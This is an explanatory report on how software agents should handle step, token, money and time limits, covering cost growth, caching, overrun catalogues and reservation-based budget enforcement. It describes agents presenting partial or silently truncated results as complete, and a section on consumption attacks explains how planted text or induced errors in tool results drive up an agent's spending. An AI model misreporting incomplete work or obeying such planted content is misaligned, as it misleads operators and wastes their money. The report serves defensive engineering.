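# What software agents should do when they reach a resource limit, and what the audit record must show

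## What is a resource limit, and what makes a failure defined?

A software agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action, usually a call to a tool such as a search engine, a company database or an email service. Nobody scripts the actions in advance, so nobody can predict exactly how many there will be or what they will cost. Operators therefore set resource limits, which cap the steps, money, time or other resources an agent may use. An agent often reaches a limit with its task half done, and the operator may or may not have decided in advance what happens then. Most of the direct evidence on this subject comes from 2026 preprints, and the people reporting a test often built the tool they are testing.

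### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, has to send it input, act on its reply and repeat the cycle. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, and many others call this software a harness.

An agent that checks a company's supplier invoices against its orders works in a loop. The orchestrator sends the model the instructions, the task and a list of tools, and the model returns a request to use one of them, such as looking up order 4471. The orchestrator carries out the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model, which then chooses its next call. Each pass through the loop is a step, and all the steps from start to finish make up a run. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to robots, and there, as in coding agents, a reply with no tool call ends the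 task. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a further stage, in which the orchestrator measures the accumulated text and condenses it once it passes a threshold.

A run normally ends when the model stops calling tools. If the model makes another lookup at every step, the loop continues, and each step tends to cost more than the last because the provider charges for the whole accumulated text every time. Providers count text in tokens, units of a few characters each. If the opening text has s tokens and every step adds r, then n steps send a total of ns + rn(n − 1)/2 tokens to the model.

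Suppose the opening text has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, of which the model writes 300. Fifty steps then send the model 1,325,000 tokens in total. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. At those prices, with no discount for repeated text, the run costs about $1.06. If the lookups return longer documents and each step adds 5,000 tokens, the run costs about $4.74.

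### What each limit leaves open

A cap on steps ends the loop, provided the counter works, but it does not cap spending. Operators usually want several caps, because limiting one resource leaves others free to grow. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lists six resources to cap together, with sample values such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds and $5, and a run ends when any one of them runs out. *Agent libOS* (2026) includes lower-level limits on bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory.

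A cap on tokens tracks the bill more closely, but only if it specifies which tokens count. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts only the tokens the agent writes. *BAGEN* (2026) adds input and output together. *Thinking Costs Tokens* counts each input token as 0.17 of an output token, the ratio of their prices. For the cheaper of the two fifty-step runs above, these rules give totals of 15,000, 1,340,000 and about 240,000 tokens, respectively. A limit of one million tokens would stop that run under *BAGEN*'s rule but not under the other two.

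The token count can also be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an error of 20–40% for the usual rule of thumb, four characters to a token, when it is applied to code or to languages other than English. For some models, a cap on reply length does not limit the cost. Khan (2026) points out in *Token Budgets* that providers of reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning tokens that such a cap does not cover.

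The orchestrator needs prices to enforce a spending cap. The software in *Concordat* (2026) counts tokens and tool calls but leaves dollar amounts to the application, since it has no price list. Money is also a poor measure when cheap actions have large consequences. The invoice agent could email four hundred suppliers for very little money. Each email is an external effect, meaning a change outside the orchestrator's control. A separate cap on calls to the email tool limits the damage better than a dollar budget.

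A time limit does not cap spending, and it may not stop work either. Ten agents running in parallel can spend ten times as much in an hour as one agent. While testing their own harness, Joshi gave a command a three-second timeout. The harness reported that the command had timed out, but the command kept running, finished its side effect and held up the run for 45 seconds.

A cap on tool calls counts a one-line lookup and a huge download equally. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* notes that a tool call costs money both in the tool's own fee and in the tokens needed to read the result. A cap on result size limits the tokens needed to read each result, but not the number of results.

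Agents can also start other agents. If each may start five and the chain may go three deep, the depth limit allows 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. Even with a cap of fifty steps for each of them and for the agent at the top, the total can reach 7,800 steps. A cap on the number of sub-agents prevents this if it holds even when the parent agent ignores it. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), software outside the agent hands out task identities from a fixed pool, and once the pool is empty, any extra sub-agents get no task. This does not limit what each sub-agent spends. *Concordat* deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, so the two cannot spend the same dollar twice.

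A memory limit can apply to the machine's memory or to the text accumulated during a run. A limit on machine memory protects the computer and has little to do with the bill. A limit on accumulated text caps the size of each call to the model but not the number of calls, because the run continues after the orchestrator condenses the text.

Each of these ceilings also needs a scope. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) observes that a per-request cap limits only a single request. AWS recommends separate ceilings for one pass of the loop, one task and one day. Budgets are also separate from permissions. In *Agent libOS*, having budget left never authorises an action that the agent may not take.

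### Soft limits, hard limits and things that resemble them

A soft limit triggers a warning or a change of behaviour while the run continues. At a hard limit, the orchestrator accepts no more ordinary work. Ye and Tan suggest basing the warning on the largest fraction the run has used of any one allowance. If a run has used 40% of its tokens, 30% of its money and 85% of its time, that figure is 85%, which is above a soft limit of 80%.

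Telling a model how much budget remains does not make the limit hard, because models often exceed a budget they have only read about. Ye and Tan therefore use a monitor outside the agent to halt it. The monitor can still act too late, because the token count for a call arrives only after the call has returned. In one of their trials, the monitor halted an agent with a 40,000-token budget after it had used 56,000 tokens. Overshoot is the amount by which actual use exceeds a hard limit, in this case 16,000 tokens. The usual remedy is a reservation, which is budget that the orchestrator sets aside before a call.

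People also use the word "limit" for several arrangements that do not bound a run at all:

- A rate limit caps use per minute or per second. Waiting cures it, and an agent that stays under the rate can run for ever.
- A quota is an allowance for a whole account over a period. Everything on the account draws on it, and it refills on a date that has nothing to do with the task.
- A billing alert sends someone a message and stops nothing. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* offers an alerts-only budget and an enforced cap as separate choices. The cap lifts itself at the start of the next month, so in effect it is a quota.

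Software also needs to distinguish between these limits. According to Joshi, an overloaded service, a short rate limit and a spent usage allowance can all give the orchestrator the same status code. An overload calls for a wait of seconds, and a rate limit for about a minute. After a spent allowance, the agent has to stop until the reset time the provider gives. An orchestrator that cannot distinguish a spent allowance from the other two retries uselessly for minutes.

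### A defined failure

A failure is defined if, for each limit, the operator has fixed five things before the run starts: the trigger, the state that the run enters, the actions still open to the agent, the party who hears about it, and the record that the orchestrator writes. "Failure" only means that the run did not do all its work within its limits. Nothing need have broken. For the invoice agent, an operator might write:

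| Limit | Trigger | Resulting state | Actions still allowed | Party informed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per run | The next call could take spending past $5 | Stopped, task incomplete | One summary of which invoices remain | The person who started the run | Amount spent, amount allowed, last finished call |
| 20 minutes per run | The clock reaches 20 minutes | Stopping | Waiting for a call already sent; no new calls | The accounts clerk on duty | Start time, trigger time, any call without an answer |
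| 100,000 characters per tool result | A lookup returns more | Running, with a shortened result | All tools, including one that fetches the rest | The model, through a note in the result | Full size, size passed on |

The oversized result does not end the run, but it belongs in the table because the agent continues with less than the tool returned.

Published systems already specify some of these things. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a tax case that runs out of retries gets a failure status, and the orchestrator keeps the trace. In *MANTA* (2026), an agent that runs out of budget or time gets one last call to the model, without tools, for a best-effort answer, and the orchestrator stores a typed stop reason (a labelled value for why the run ended). *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey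 of agents that help run networks and cloud services, gives a model procedure that stops when a budget runs out and escalates the matter to someone, along with every tool call and its output.

Operators have to decide beforehand whether using exactly the full budget counts as a violation. Ye and Tan define a run as within its constraints while use is less than or equal to the budget, and as in violation once use is greater than or equal to it, so an agent with ten rounds that finishes in its tenth meets both definitions. This is a small slip in a careful paper, but if an operator leaves the ambiguity in place, the result will depend on which condition the code checks first.

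A trigger may also never fire. Bilal and colleagues warn that their own procedure is not guaranteed to end if the agent can produce empty plans without advancing any counter. Joshi lists a similar fault, in which a path through the code skips the step counter and the run never reaches its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work and found six cases where they had declared a bound in a readable place but enforced it nowhere. An operator who has only written the limit down does not yet have a defined failure. The definition also has to cover work still under way when the trigger fires. This requires bounded stopping, which means stopping with known upper limits on the time, spending and external effects that follow.

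In a crash, by comparison, the process stops and leaves its work unresolved, so whoever looks next has to work out whether the last email was sent. One of Joshi's corner cases is harder to notice, because the software handles an error where it occurs and records the run as "completed", so the history shows no sign of a problem.

Silent truncation is the removal of part of a text without notice. Truncation itself is common. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found marks of shortened output in fewer than 1% of tool results (518 of 56,164), but most runs (367 of 600) had at least one such result. It concludes that the software should indicate what it has removed and provide a way to get it back.

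*SilentProbe* (2026) studied tools that fail without reporting an error. Of 94 runs that ended on an empty result, 11 included a retry, and none recovered anything. Silent failures led to a false "nothing found" in 41% of cases, to an unhedged one in 28%, and to an invented figure in 12%. The study covered tool failures, so its figures apply to size limits only by analogy. But a model that reads half a list with no note at the end has no more reason to suspect a problem than one whose tool fails silently.

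A half-finished answer presented as complete is probably the worst of these, because it looks like success. If the invoice agent runs out of budget after 60 of 100 invoices and reports that it found no discrepancies, the report is true of the invoices it read, but the accounts department will pay the other 40 unchecked. Joshi's rule requires the software to either withdraw a reply that breaks off or keep it and mark it as partial. Joshi's own harness broke this rule in testing. When a connection closed early without the usual finishing signal, the harness displayed and stored the fragment as a whole answer.

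### Failing closed and failing open

Controls break too, and the operator has to choose what happens when they do. A gas heater shuts its valve if the pilot flame goes out. This is called failing closed, because the fault stops the activity. An electric lock on a fire exit fails open, releasing when the power goes out, because a door that stayed shut could kill people.

Agents raise the same choice when the orchestrator has a spending cap but no price for the model in use. Joshi describes software that shows the unknown price as zero, and software that refuses to start a capped run. The first fails open, because the agent works and the cap never trips. The second fails closed, and the operator gets no work done until someone supplies a price. For a spending cap, refusing seems clearly right to me, whether the operator is cautious or careless, because a cap that cannot trip only appears to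 control spending.

### Debugging logs and audit records

Programmers keep debugging logs to find faults. They record whatever helps, in as much detail as they like, and delete the logs when they take up too much room. Bilal and colleagues write that logs in large computer systems are often unstructured and inconsistent between components. Traces, which follow a single request through a system, cover only a sample of requests, they note. They contrast both with change records, which capture intent, approval and accountability.

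An audit record is an entry the operator keeps so that someone else can later establish what happened. A debugging log may contain every word the model wrote but omit the limit in force at the time, or the name of the person who raised it. The programmer using the log knows those things or can ask a colleague, but an outsider cannot, and may have reason to doubt what the colleague says. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their orchestrator for such an outsider. It adds each verdict on a piece of work to an append-only ledger, and a third party with only the run's files can check that every part marked as done has a verdict from a checker the agent could not alter.

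## How do agents come to exceed their limits?

An agent's bill grows faster than its step count, and an operator who overlooks this will set budgets that ordinary runs exceed. The earlier formula for the tokens a run sends, ns + rn(n − 1)/2, has one term for the opening text and another for everything added since. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the opening text is 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500, the second term is larger than the first by the fourth step. A run of 50 steps sends 1,937,500 tokens, and a run of 100 steps sends 7,625,000, nearly four times as many.

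Short trials therefore underestimate how many tokens a long run will send. Ten steps of this agent send 87,500 tokens, or 8,750 per step. At that rate, a hundred steps would send 875,000, but they actually send almost nine times as many.

The timing of a large result matters as much as its size. If a lookup returns an extra 20,000 tokens at step 5 of a fifty-step run, those tokens go back to the model in each of the remaining 45 steps, which adds 900,000 tokens unless the orchestrator condenses the text. The same result at step 45 adds 100,000.

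### What caching changes

Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider keeps its processed form of a text and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same words. The price list in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets the cost of storing text at 1.25 times the normal input price and the cost of reading it back at 0.1 times, or 0.025 times for two of its newest models. At the prices for Claude Opus 5, $5 per million input tokens, the input for the two runs above costs:

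| Steps | Tokens sent | No caching | Every step finds the earlier text in the cache | Every step stores the whole text again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,937,500 | $9.69 | $1.40 | $12.11 |
| 100 | 7,625,000 | $38.13 | $4.68 | $47.66 |

If the cache always works, the runs cost 14.5% and 12.3% of the full price. The longer run still costs more than three times as much as the shorter one, so caching lowers the cost, but cost still grows faster than run length.

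The last column shows what happens when something near the start of the text, such as a timestamp in the instructions, changes at every step. Anthropic warns that the customer then pays to store the text on every request and never reads any of it back, which is worse than not caching at all. By default, stored text also expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the agent spends six minutes on a slow tool before its hundredth step, that step costs about 94 cents instead of 8. A run can therefore exceed a dollar budget based on cached prices even if it takes no more steps than usual.

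*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested caching in research agents on four models, with forty sessions for each model and caching method. With the best method for each model, caching cut costs by between 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 80% (GPT-5.2). Most of the saving came from the 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions that every agent carried. Savings could be quite different for an agent with short instructions and long tool results.

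Caching can also lead an orchestrator to undercount tokens. Anthropic reports tokens written to the cache, tokens read from it and all other input tokens in three separate fields, and "input_tokens" holds only the last of these. An orchestrator that adds up only that field will miss nearly all the input in a well-cached run and let the run go far past its token budget.

### Ordinary work that runs out

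Many runs reach a limit even though nothing has gone wrong. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, August 2025) examined failed runs from five sets of benchmark tasks. The researchers allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, after checking that every task could be solved within those limits. Running out of turns or tokens accounted for 45% of failures in tasks about returning and exchanging shop orders, and 83% in tasks about customer records. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, all from spring 2025 and long since superseded.

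The percentages rest on very few cases. With GPT-4.1 they correspond to 5 of 11 failures in one set and 5 of 6 in the other. Each set had thirty tasks, so about one task in six reached the limit in each. The counts are also safer to use because the paper's percentages conflict with one another. The paper attributes 88% of GPT-4.1's shop failures to mishandled information, which leaves at most 12% for other causes, not 45%.

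The agents reached their limits doing routine work. In the customer-records tasks, one lookup could return more than 200 cases, and to average their handling times the agent had to write out the whole list again as input to the averaging tool. In the shop tasks, agents often took four to seven turns to fetch the customer's profile and orders before starting on the request. Song and colleagues changed the tools so that a lookup also returned the result of the call that usually came next. With the same model and limits, the agents then completed three of the five tasks in each set on which they had previously run out.

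Improving an agent can also increase the resources it needs. In a set of tasks on medical records, agents often failed because they read only the first part of a patient's history. Once the tool showed how many records remained, those failures disappeared, but agents ran out of budget on four tasks, up from none. An operator who sets a budget from past runs should check that the agents in those runs did all the required work.

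### Faults that keep an agent spending

The main evidence on faults is a catalogue of budget overruns that Khan published in June 2026, alongside a tool for preventing them. Khan chose 21 agent projects from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code and bug reports. Each had at least a thousand stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or already had a complaint about runaway costs. Searching their bug reports for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop" helped produce a list of 167 candidates, of which 110 went into the catalogue. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed incidents. The 47 supplementary entries are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

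Each entry quotes the report it is based on and has one of four labels, such as "unfixed bug" or "feature request". A second rater labelled the entries without seeing the first set of labels. The two raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) This agreement does not directly support the figure of 63, because Khan got that figure from a separate grouping that nobody can reproduce by filtering on the labels.

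Khan also sorted the 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | A failing call goes out again and again |
| Poor cost reporting | 22 | 9 | Usage figures are missing or wrong |
| Context amplification | 13 | 7 | The accumulated text keeps growing |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 | Stored material multiplies the cost |
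| Missing budget control | 12 | 6 | The software has no overall cap, or a broken one |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Parallel sub-agents overspend a shared allowance |
| Dropped options | 6 | 3 | The software ignores a setting it should pass to the provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | An image enters the text as a huge string of characters |

Retry loops use more tokens with each attempt if the attempts pass through the model, because the next attempt has to include every earlier error message. In a fan-out, several sub-agents check the shared budget before any of them has recorded its spending, so they all find enough money left and go ahead. In one case, a single image took up 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's context window.

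Some overruns came from parts of the software that were supposed to help. In one project, a component that used a model to observe the run sent up to two million tokens in a single call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the step that condenses the accumulated text went into a loop, and one user spent $235 in four days. The log of a related report pointed to at least ten more reports of the same pattern, all from August to December 2025. Leaving the text uncondensed can also cause problems, but a maintainer of the agent library smolagents explained that the project had decided against shortening past steps because that "would introduce silent errors", a reasonable concern given how models behave when data goes missing without notice.

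The largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 reported by one user, makes up most of its monetary total. Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two of hearing about it, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

The mechanism counts are approximate. A second rater also assigned the entries to mechanisms, and the two raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44). They agreed reasonably well on poor cost reporting (0.78) and media (0.65), but the other categories overlapped. For example, one user asked for a way to switch off retries after a timeout because the software was ignoring the existing setting, and that report fits both "retry loop" and "dropped options". The paper is inconsistent here too, since another passage says that no second rater coded the mechanisms. Retry loops are probably the most common type in this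 collection, but the exact count of 27 is unreliable.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently built projects, but not how common they are, because Khan picked projects partly for their past cost problems and nobody knows how many runs went well. It also omits commercial products that keep their bug reports private. As a partial check, Khan chose twenty popular agent projects without regard to cost complaints and found qualifying reports in twelve, though only one rater assessed the reports. The number of entries per year rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but Khan declines to call this an acceleration because the number of agent projects also grew.

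### Attacks by consumption

An attacker can also make an agent exceed its limits. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to drive up an agent's resource use, assuming the attacker has no direct access to the agent or its orchestrator and controls only something the agent reads, such as a document, a database record or an error message.

In persistent context amplification, the attacker plants extra text in a legitimate tool result. The text stays in the agent's history, so the victim pays to process it again at every later step. Like any long result, it costs most when it arrives early. An oversized tool output is so long or complex that it makes the following calls expensive, and it may also lead the model to write long replies and make needless lookups. In an error-induced loop, the tool keeps returning errors, timeouts or invalid responses, and the agent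 retries, adjusts its request or replans without making progress. An operator reading the log could easily mistake this for a broken service, because it looks just like the most common fault in Khan's catalogue.

These attacks are hard to notice because the agent may still finish its task, so checking its answers may not reveal them. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if it wastes money, whether or not the agent finishes the task. They cite an earlier study in which attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

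Rate limits do not help much either. In an example from the non-profit organisation OWASP, quoted by the security news site SC Media, the cost of a turn climbs from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, and no single request is large enough to trigger a limit. If the rise is steady, a session of 100 turns costs about $25. OWASP also mentions costs of hundreds of dollars, which would take many such sessions or much longer ones. It ranks this kind of unbounded consumption sixth among the risks to language-model applications in 2026.

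The security company Forcepoint simulated a related attack in 2026. Its research agent had instructions to follow up related topics, and a poisoned source kept supplying more of them. According to SC Media, without limits the agent made 500 tool calls and spent $10. With a call budget, a cap on recursion and an automatic cut-off, it made one call and spent $0.02.

This contrast comes from a vendor's demonstration and is weak evidence of real losses. The tool was simulated, and the $10 follows from two numbers Forcepoint chose: the price of two cents per call and the ceiling of 500 calls at which the unprotected run ended. A cut-off after one call could also stop legitimate work, because one call allows very little research. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack in the real world.

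### Reported losses

First-hand accounts of losses are scarce. In one, *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026), Semafor's technology editor describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an old project on a computer he reached remotely. He then went abroad, where a poor connection kept him from checking on it. The agent went through the same data over and over. He had never limited automatic top-ups, so his account kept buying credit $5 at a time, on some days more than twenty times. The bill came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave no refund. The charges are a matter of record, but the agent's own explanation, that it had taken its instructions too literally, is weak evidence of the cause.

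A company can overspend without any agent getting stuck in a loop. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months, by April. The cause was heavy use by many people at once, which no limit on a single run would have caught. The company has since capped each employee at $1,500 a month for each coding tool.

A widely repeated story about a $47,000 agent loop is unverified. The sum is more than twenty times the largest loss Khan recorded, so the incident is not in Khan's catalogue. The story is a poor basis for setting a budget until a bill or an account from the operator is found.

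Surveys suggest that smaller overruns are routine, though the figures come from interested parties. In November, Cognizant (2026), a consultancy that sells a product for controlling AI costs, published a survey of 250 senior managers responsible for technology spending at companies in the United States, Britain and India with revenue of at least $500 million. Almost all of their organisations (97%) had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, but a single slight overrun would count. The share reporting a material effect on budgets or operations, 36%, is more informative, although respondents presumably judged for themselves what was "material". Only 32% had software that stops an agent when it keeps repeating itself, the least common safeguard in the survey.

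## Can a limit be enforced before it is exceeded?

An orchestrator can enforce a token or money limit before it is exceeded if it reserves the most a call could use before sending it, and refuses the call when too little is left. This works only if several assumptions about the provider hold, and it usually leaves part of the budget unspent. Many agent frameworks use simpler methods, either counting steps or adding up the cost after each call.

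### Counting steps and checking afterwards

A step counter does not measure cost. Before each pass through the loop, the orchestrator checks whether the run has reached the maximum number of steps. If it has, the orchestrator stops the run; otherwise it adds one to the count and continues. If no call can cost more than m, a limit of n steps also caps spending at nm, but few operators know m, and it grows as text accumulates.

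A cost check compares the money spent so far with the cap, but leaves out the cost of the next call. If spending is below the cap, the orchestrator sends the call, reads the usage figures when the reply arrives, and adds the cost to the total. If the cap is $1.00, the run has spent $0.99 and the next call will cost $0.75, the check passes and the total reaches $1.74. The orchestrator refuses the call after that, but the run has already exceeded the cap.

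When calls go out one at a time, the overshoot is smaller than the cost of the last call. It can still be significant in a long run, because the late calls carry the most text. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 1,500 tokens per step, the hundredth call costs about 75 cents at Claude Opus 5's uncached input price.

Ye and Tan write that a monitor that relies on the provider's usage figure cannot stop a single expensive call, though it can stop the calls after it. Even when the provider sends the reply piece by piece, the total still comes at the end. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), which studies how to choose a model for each task on a fixed budget, models this behaviour as a "halt-after-crossing" rule. The rule does no harm to a developer with $100 a month and calls that cost a few cents, but it matters when one call can cost a large share of the budget.

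An operator who knows the most a single call can use can stop the run when less than that amount remains before the cap. This is a crude form of reservation that sets aside the same amount for every call.

### Khan's comparison of the methods

Khan tested all three methods on one task, a retry loop rebuilt from a bug report about LangGraph, a library for building agents. The cap was $0.0054, and each combination of method and model had ten runs. LangGraph and two similar libraries, CrewAI and AutoGen, ran with step limits that people commonly suggest as cost protection. Two other arrangements checked the cost after each call. One did so inside the agent's program, and the other at LiteLLM, a gateway, which is a single point through which all of an agent's calls pass. Khan's own tool reserved the maximum cost in advance. The table gives average spending as a share of the cap:

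| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit of 20 (LangGraph) | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| Limit of 5 rounds (CrewAI) | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| Limit of 4 turns (AutoGen) | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call, in the program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check after each call, at the gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

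In the ten runs behind the 1,395% figure, the step counter never triggered because the agents finished within their five rounds, but by then they had spent almost fourteen times the cap. Khan acknowledges that step counters are not cost controls, but operators use them as if they were. A run may also end before it reaches the counter's limit, as happened when Llama wrote malformed tool calls and CrewAI's internal retries ran out.

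Reservation scored 0% only because the tool refused the first call, so the agent did no work. Khan also reports separate runs without a cap, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped by itself after three steps, at 66% of the capped runs' limit. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the reservation blocked a job that would have fitted within the limit.

With Claude Sonnet 4 and a higher cap, each of the five other methods exceeded the cap in all 30 of its runs, and the reservation method never did. These runs used a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the model's choices, so 30 runs are little more than one observation. A further 160 runs at four temperatures are better evidence. None exceeded the cap, and the tool made no false refusals. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter given the same cost estimates also stayed within the cap in 30 runs. So in that case the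 benefit comes from reserving in advance, which an operator can do without Khan's software.

Khan's paper defines its unit as a thousandth of a cent, but two of its calculations work only if the unit is a tenth of that, so its dollar amounts are uncertain. The percentages do not depend on the unit.

### Reserve, dispatch, settle, release

Chen and colleagues set out the whole procedure for a gateway that counts tokens:

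1. **Reserve.** The gateway computes a quote, which is the most the call can use: q = I + δ + O. Here I is the token count of the complete request, δ a margin for counting errors, and O the cap on the reply. If the account holds less than q, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise it moves q out of the account and saves a record of the reservation.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is sending the call, and sends it. If the outcome then becomes unknown, the reservation stays in place and the gateway does not simply try again.
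3. **Settle.** When a verifiable usage report arrives, the gateway charges the actual amount, whether or not the call succeeded, and returns the rest to the account it came from.
4. **Release.** The gateway checks the result and any side effects before it hands the result to the agent.

For a cap in money, the orchestrator multiplies each part of the quote by its price. At the GPT-5.4 mini prices given earlier, a request of 19,000 tokens with a margin of 1,000 and a reply cap of 2,000 would cost up to 1.5 cents for input and 0.9 cents for output, so the orchestrator reserves 2.4 cents. If the request uses none of the margin and the model writes only 300 tokens, the call costs 1.56 cents and the orchestrator returns the other 0.84 cents to the budget.

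At every moment, the cap equals settled spending plus reservations in flight plus unspent credit. With a cap of $1.00, a call that reserves 8 cents and costs 5 moves through the ledger like this:

| Event | Settled | In flight | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | $0.90 | $0.00 | $0.10 |
| Reservation | $0.90 | $0.08 | $0.02 |
| Settlement | $0.95 | $0.00 | $0.05 |

Chen and colleagues split the unspent credit into three accounts, which gives the full rule

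H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery,

where H is the cap, S settled spending and P the reservations and other costs not yet settled. A_node is credit already granted to particular sub-tasks, A_ordinary is credit not yet granted to anyone, and A_recovery is a separate pool for resuming interrupted work. Money moves between the terms, but the sum never changes. Since none of the terms can fall below zero, settled spending cannot exceed H.

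The orchestrator can also use the ledger to decide whether to queue a refused call. Suppose another agent asks for 8 cents while the first call is in flight. Only 2 cents are free, but up to 8 more may be returned when the first call settles, so the request can wait. If the first call settles at 5 cents and nothing else is in flight, only 5 cents remain and no more can be returned, so the refusal is final.

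Systems differ on how to handle a call whose outcome stays unclear. Chen and colleagues leave the reservation pending until someone establishes the cost. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum if no better measurement is available, and releases the full reservation only with proof that the call never started. Either way, the agent cannot spend that money again in the meantime.

Chen and colleagues tested their design on customer-service tasks with two recent models, comparing it with an agent that had the same task plan but none of the controls. Without an attack, both agents using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. When an attacker inserted 512 KiB of repetitive text into a tool result, the unprotected agent used an average of 912,800 tokens, and the protected agent used 76.9% fewer. The reduction was only 5.1% against repeated false timeouts. It was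 22.5% under the heaviest attack on the accumulated text, where the protected agent also completed fewer tasks (43% against 57%). The design combines budgets with progress checks, a cap on the size of tool results and several other measures, so these figures cannot show how much of the reduction came from the reservations.

### The conditions for the bound

If every call costs no more than its reservation, and the ledger never reserves more than it holds, total spending stays within the cap. Khan proves this under several assumptions, four of which concern the provider.

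**The input estimate must not be too low.** The safest simple estimate is the length of the request in bytes, because a token normally covers at least one byte. But a provider can add its own text after the request arrives, for instance when it expands tool descriptions. In Khan's tests with Anthropic's models, the actual input was at most 1.88 times the estimate, just within the tool's safety factor of 2. A cruder version of the tool also reserved budget before each call, but it spent 168% of the cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on Llama because its estimates left out part of the request.

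**The provider must enforce the cap on output.** Without this, the reply could be any length and no finite reservation would be safe.

**The usage report must be accurate.** Settlement returns the difference between the reservation and the reported cost. If a call reserves 10 cents and costs 8, but the provider reports 4, the orchestrator returns 6 cents when it should return 2. Khan found four bug reports about missing or wrong usage data in one agent library, and simulated 1,000 sessions at each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by 138% on average. The ledger showed no overspending because it contained only the reported charges.

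Comparing the ledger with the provider's actual billing after every three calls reduced the overshoot in the latter case to 593 sessions and an average of 22.9%. An operator can also remove this condition by charging each call its full reservation and never returning the unused part, but this gets much less work done per dollar. Alternatively, the operator can charge the full reservation only when the usage report is doubtful. Khan notes that when a client cancels a reply partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive, and in that case it is prudent to charge the full reservation. The same problem arises when an orchestrator misreads an accurate report, for instance by leaving out cached text.

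**Prices must stay the same for the whole run.** If they rose halfway through, every later reservation would be too small. A reservation at the normal input price is also too small whenever the provider has to cache the whole text again, because the provider charges more than that price to store text.

Chen and colleagues also specify what happens if a condition fails. If reported usage exceeds the quote, the gateway logs a violation, sends nothing further and ends the run. The run may already have exceeded the cap by then, and they state that the guarantee does not cover such a run.

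### Hidden reasoning tokens

Before they answer, reasoning models generate hidden text that OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls reasoning tokens. Khan claims that the cap on output does not cover these tokens, and puts their number at 5 to 50 times the visible output. If both claims are right, the guarantee fails by a wide margin. In the example above, the output for a visible reply of 300 tokens with 15,000 hidden ones would cost almost 7 cents, against the 0.9 cents reserved for it.

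Current documentation contradicts Khan on this, provided the orchestrator sets the right parameter. Atty, writing for OpenAI in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, explains that "max_tokens" had meant both the tokens generated and the tokens returned. Reasoning models generate more than they return, so OpenAI introduced "max_completion_tokens" to cap generation. OpenAI's newer interface uses "max_output_tokens", which counts both reasoning and final output, according to official guidance quoted in *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes "max_tokens" as a hard limit on total output, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* says the same for those on Amazon's cloud.

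Khan recommends a different Anthropic setting, the thinking budget, as a cap that client software cannot bypass, but Anthropic describes it as "a target rather than a strict cap". An orchestrator should therefore base its reservation on the ceiling for total output and treat the thinking budget as a way to save money. This advice relies on the vendors' own descriptions, so an operator should compare that ceiling with billed usage before relying on it.

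Reservations must be large to cover reasoning. A low ceiling requires only a small reservation, but the model may use all of it on reasoning and return no visible answer. With a generous ceiling, most of the reservation goes unused. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on calls with extended thinking. Reasoning may also be on by default in a newer model. According to AWS, a request that ran without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5, and the customer is billed for it unless they explicitly turn it off. A reservation based on the usual length of replies is then too small, while one based on the ceiling still covers the call.

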